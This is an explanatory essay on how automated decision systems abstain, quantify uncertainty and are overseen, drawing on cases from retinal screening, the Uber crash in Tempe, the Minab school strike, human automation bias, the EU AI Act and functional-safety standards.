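The eye-screening system IDx-DR instead abstains when its photographs of the retina are not good enough. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, without a specialist interpreting the images. The system checks the quality of the photographs first. If they fail, staff take new ones or send the patient to a specialist. If they pass, the system recommends either a referral or another screening in a year.

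Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 patients in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). It obtained usable images for 96.1% of patients. Among those, it detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the others.

The quality check assesses the photograph for problems such as blur, so it works even if the system can't judge its own diagnosis. But it can't detect a wrong diagnosis from a clear photograph. If 250 of 1,000 patients with clear photographs have the disease, the system will miss about 32 of them and tell them to come back in a year, with nothing in the result to distinguish them from healthy patients.

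Rejecting images can also burden patients. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied a similar system in Thai clinics. In its first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted, often because of poor lighting. Some patients then had to travel to another clinic on another day, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong with the eye. The designers had chosen a strict standard for a place where abstaining had a high cost, in the cost rule's sense.

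### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. It guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows:

1. For each patient, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
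2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th from the bottom. Say this is 0.8.
3. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis with a score of 0.8 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.2.

If the model gives a new patient a probability of 0.70 for influenza, 0.25 for pneumonia and 0.05 for a blood clot, the set contains influenza and pneumonia. The program can pass the case to a doctor when the set contains more than one diagnosis, as it does here, and act when it contains only one.

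The guarantee has a short proof. If the new patient is like the earlier ones, the score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets.

The assumption about the new patient, called exchangeability, can fail, for example, when the hospital buys a new scanner, a new disease appears, or the model moves to a clinic with older patients. The program will still produce sets in the same way, but the 90% guarantee will no longer apply.

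Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee covers all patients together, not the ones the program acts on. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients get a set with one diagnosis. The method allows about 100 errors, and all of them could be among the 800, an error rate of 12.5%. In those cases, the model would have given a wrong diagnosis a high probability and the right one almost none, so the set would look as decisive as a correct one. The share of sets that contain the right diagnosis can also be above 90% for skin diseases and below 90% for preventive medicine. A hospital can repeat the procedure for each specialty, but it needs enough past cases in each.

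Guaranteeing a very low error rate takes many cases here as well. To promise that the diagnoses it includes will contain the correct one 99.9% of the time, the hospital needs at least 999 past patients, because with fewer the method has to include every possible diagnosis.

### Monitors that force a safe state

A threshold and a conformal set both depend on the model's own probabilities. Engineers can instead add a separate monitor, a much simpler program that checks whether the system is about to do something dangerous and takes over if so. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a well-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, well-tested one stands by. The monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it.

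For a car, such a monitor might calculate the distance needed to stop. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration, the distance is

v × t + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², needs 10 + 28.6, or about 39 metres, to stop. The monitor brakes if anything solid in the car's path is closer than that, whether it's a person, a bicycle or a sofa. A mistake in the main program's classification therefore can't affect the monitor's decision.

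The monitor will miss an object that its sensors don't detect. It will also allow any wrong decision that stays within its limits. A monitor on an infusion pump can block a dose that would be dangerous for anyone, but it will allow a normal dose of the wrong drug.

A monitor with false inputs can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent, as the stall protection on the Lufthansa A321 nearly did. It lowered the nose, which is the safe response to a real stall but is dangerous in normal flight. A factory robot can stop safely, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state.

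### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with no crosswalk nearby. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and reconstructed what the software had concluded from its sensors.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
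|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
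| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It normally predicted an object's movement from its type and its earlier positions. But whenever it changed the type, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. A single position doesn't show speed, so each time the software treated the woman as stationary, although she had been walking steadily towards the car's lane. If the type then stayed the same for a moment, the software treated her as a vehicle or a cyclist following the lane.

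The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 243 feet away and travelling at 44.8 mph. Within the software's own braking limits, it could have stopped in about 140 feet.

The software could have detected an error from its changing classifications alone. The same object can't be a vehicle one moment and a bicycle the next, so some of the classifications had to be false. The positions that the software discarded would also have conflicted with its prediction that she was stationary. A program that compared its successive conclusions could have slowed the car while it resolved the conflict. Instead, this software discarded evidence of its error each time it changed the classification. It reported no fault in any sensor or system during the trip.

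This signal is easier to recognise after a crash than before one. The NTSB report doesn't cover how often classifications changed when there was no danger. If they changed for every bush and road sign, a car that slowed each time would have been almost unusable. But keeping an object's earlier positions after its classification changed would not by itself have caused extra braking, and Uber changed the software to do this after the crash.

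To reduce false alarms, Uber had also programmed the software to hold back the brakes for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when this second began. When the second ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not permit emergency braking just to make a collision less severe. 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

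Under the cost rule, the risk that an unnecessary hard stop might cause a rear-end collision is weighed against the risk that a missed pedestrian can die. Waiting one second makes sense only if the human operator can be relied on to act in that time. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

Volvo had also fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking system. This switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the companies expected the two systems' radars to interfere and there was no way to set which system's commands the brakes would follow if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result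 might have been worse. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving.

### The school in Minab

In Tempe, current information contradicted the software's predictions, but a system that relies on old records may have no current information to contradict them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

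US officials have told reporters that the site had been classified as military years earlier. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of US press reports, satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A US analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes the missed note.

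AI's role is disputed. The military planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. The officials quoted by 凤凰网 said some command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people instead.

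In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that the US government had not directly accepted blame. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

If the reports are right, the military held both the false conclusion and, outside its main database, the information that it was false. A program that read only the main database could not have found the contradiction, but it could have checked the age of the record. If 2% of buildings change their use each year, a ten-year-old record has about an 18% chance of being out of date, since 0.98¹⁰ is about 0.82. By the cost rule, that would be reason enough to obtain a new image before a strike, even if every stored fact supported the target.

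### What a human overseer can see

Designers often respond to concerns about such systems by requiring a person to approve each decision. How much this helps depends mainly on what the person can see. Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of cases. A reviewer who examines each case independently and catches 90% of the errors leaves 0.5% of cases wrong. A reviewer who reads only the machine's summary and catches 20% of the errors leaves 4% wrong.

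A reviewer who sees only the machine's account can notice a contradiction or a gap in the argument. But if the account is coherent and starts from a false record, the reviewer is no better able than the machine to notice the error. This may have happened before the strike on Minab. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared older satellite photographs with current ones. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target.

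Even people who have independent information may not use it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating of how suspicious it looked, supposedly from an AI system. Twelve of the ratings were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 45%. They could all see the image, so the suggestion must have affected how they read it.

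One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. The procedure therefore preserved their independence but also led them to reject some good advice. It is more useful as a check on the machine than as a way to get the best answer in every case.

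The operator in Tempe could have gotten the best kind of independent information by looking at the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But she was looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. The investigators called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether the operators were watching the road.

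Reviewers can therefore become worse at catching a machine's errors as the machine becomes more reliable. If a program errs once in 10,000 cases, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day will see an error about once every 200 working days. Airport security services deal with this by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images their staff inspect. This gives the staff something to find and lets the services measure how many threats are missed. A hospital could test its reviewers with known errors in the same way, provided nobody acts on those errors.

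Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether the answer was right. Such a check is outside feedback and comes too late for the case in question, but it is the only way to find out how many errors the other checks have missed, or whether a stated confidence of 99.9% is justified.

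### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI systems classified as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require a system to estimate the chance that a particular answer is wrong.

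Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness alone may not help much, since the experienced radiologists presumably knew that software makes mistakes. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If both reviewers are looking at the same poor photograph, their errors will be correlated.

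These rules do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including uses in recruitment, policing and emergency medical triage. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the technical standards they need before the requirements begin.

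The Act would not have governed the decisions in Tempe or Minab even if they had been made in Europe after those dates. It excludes systems used only for military purposes, and it leaves the detailed requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation.

### Functional-safety standards

Engineers have much older rules for machines whose failure can injure people. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels of safety integrity. For a system that operates continuously, the highest level in the 2010 edition requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The standard requires designers to account for common-cause failures, so they can't simply multiply the failure rates of two similar sensors. At the three highest levels, it also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

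ISO 26262 applies the same approach to road vehicles. For the most dangerous functions, the 2018 edition calls for at least 99% of relevant hardware failures, weighted by how often they occur, to be harmless by themselves or covered by a safety mechanism. The mechanism must also bring the vehicle to a safe state quickly enough to prevent harm.

These figures cover hardware failures, but in Tempe the sensors worked and Uber's software ran as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise when a function is inadequate even though nothing has failed. It requires developers to look for situations the system can't handle, both foreseeable ones, such as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and ones nobody has thought of yet. They must then reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

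Guidance for trained networks is more recent. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, describes ways to use AI in safety functions, including supervision by a conventional program, but sets no requirements. Under ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, developers of AI for road vehicles are expected to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk from the AI's errors is acceptable. For a trained network, that evidence has to come largely from tests on cases with known answers. A single car would have to drive for more than 34,000 years without a dangerous error to confirm that such errors occur less than once in 100 million hours.
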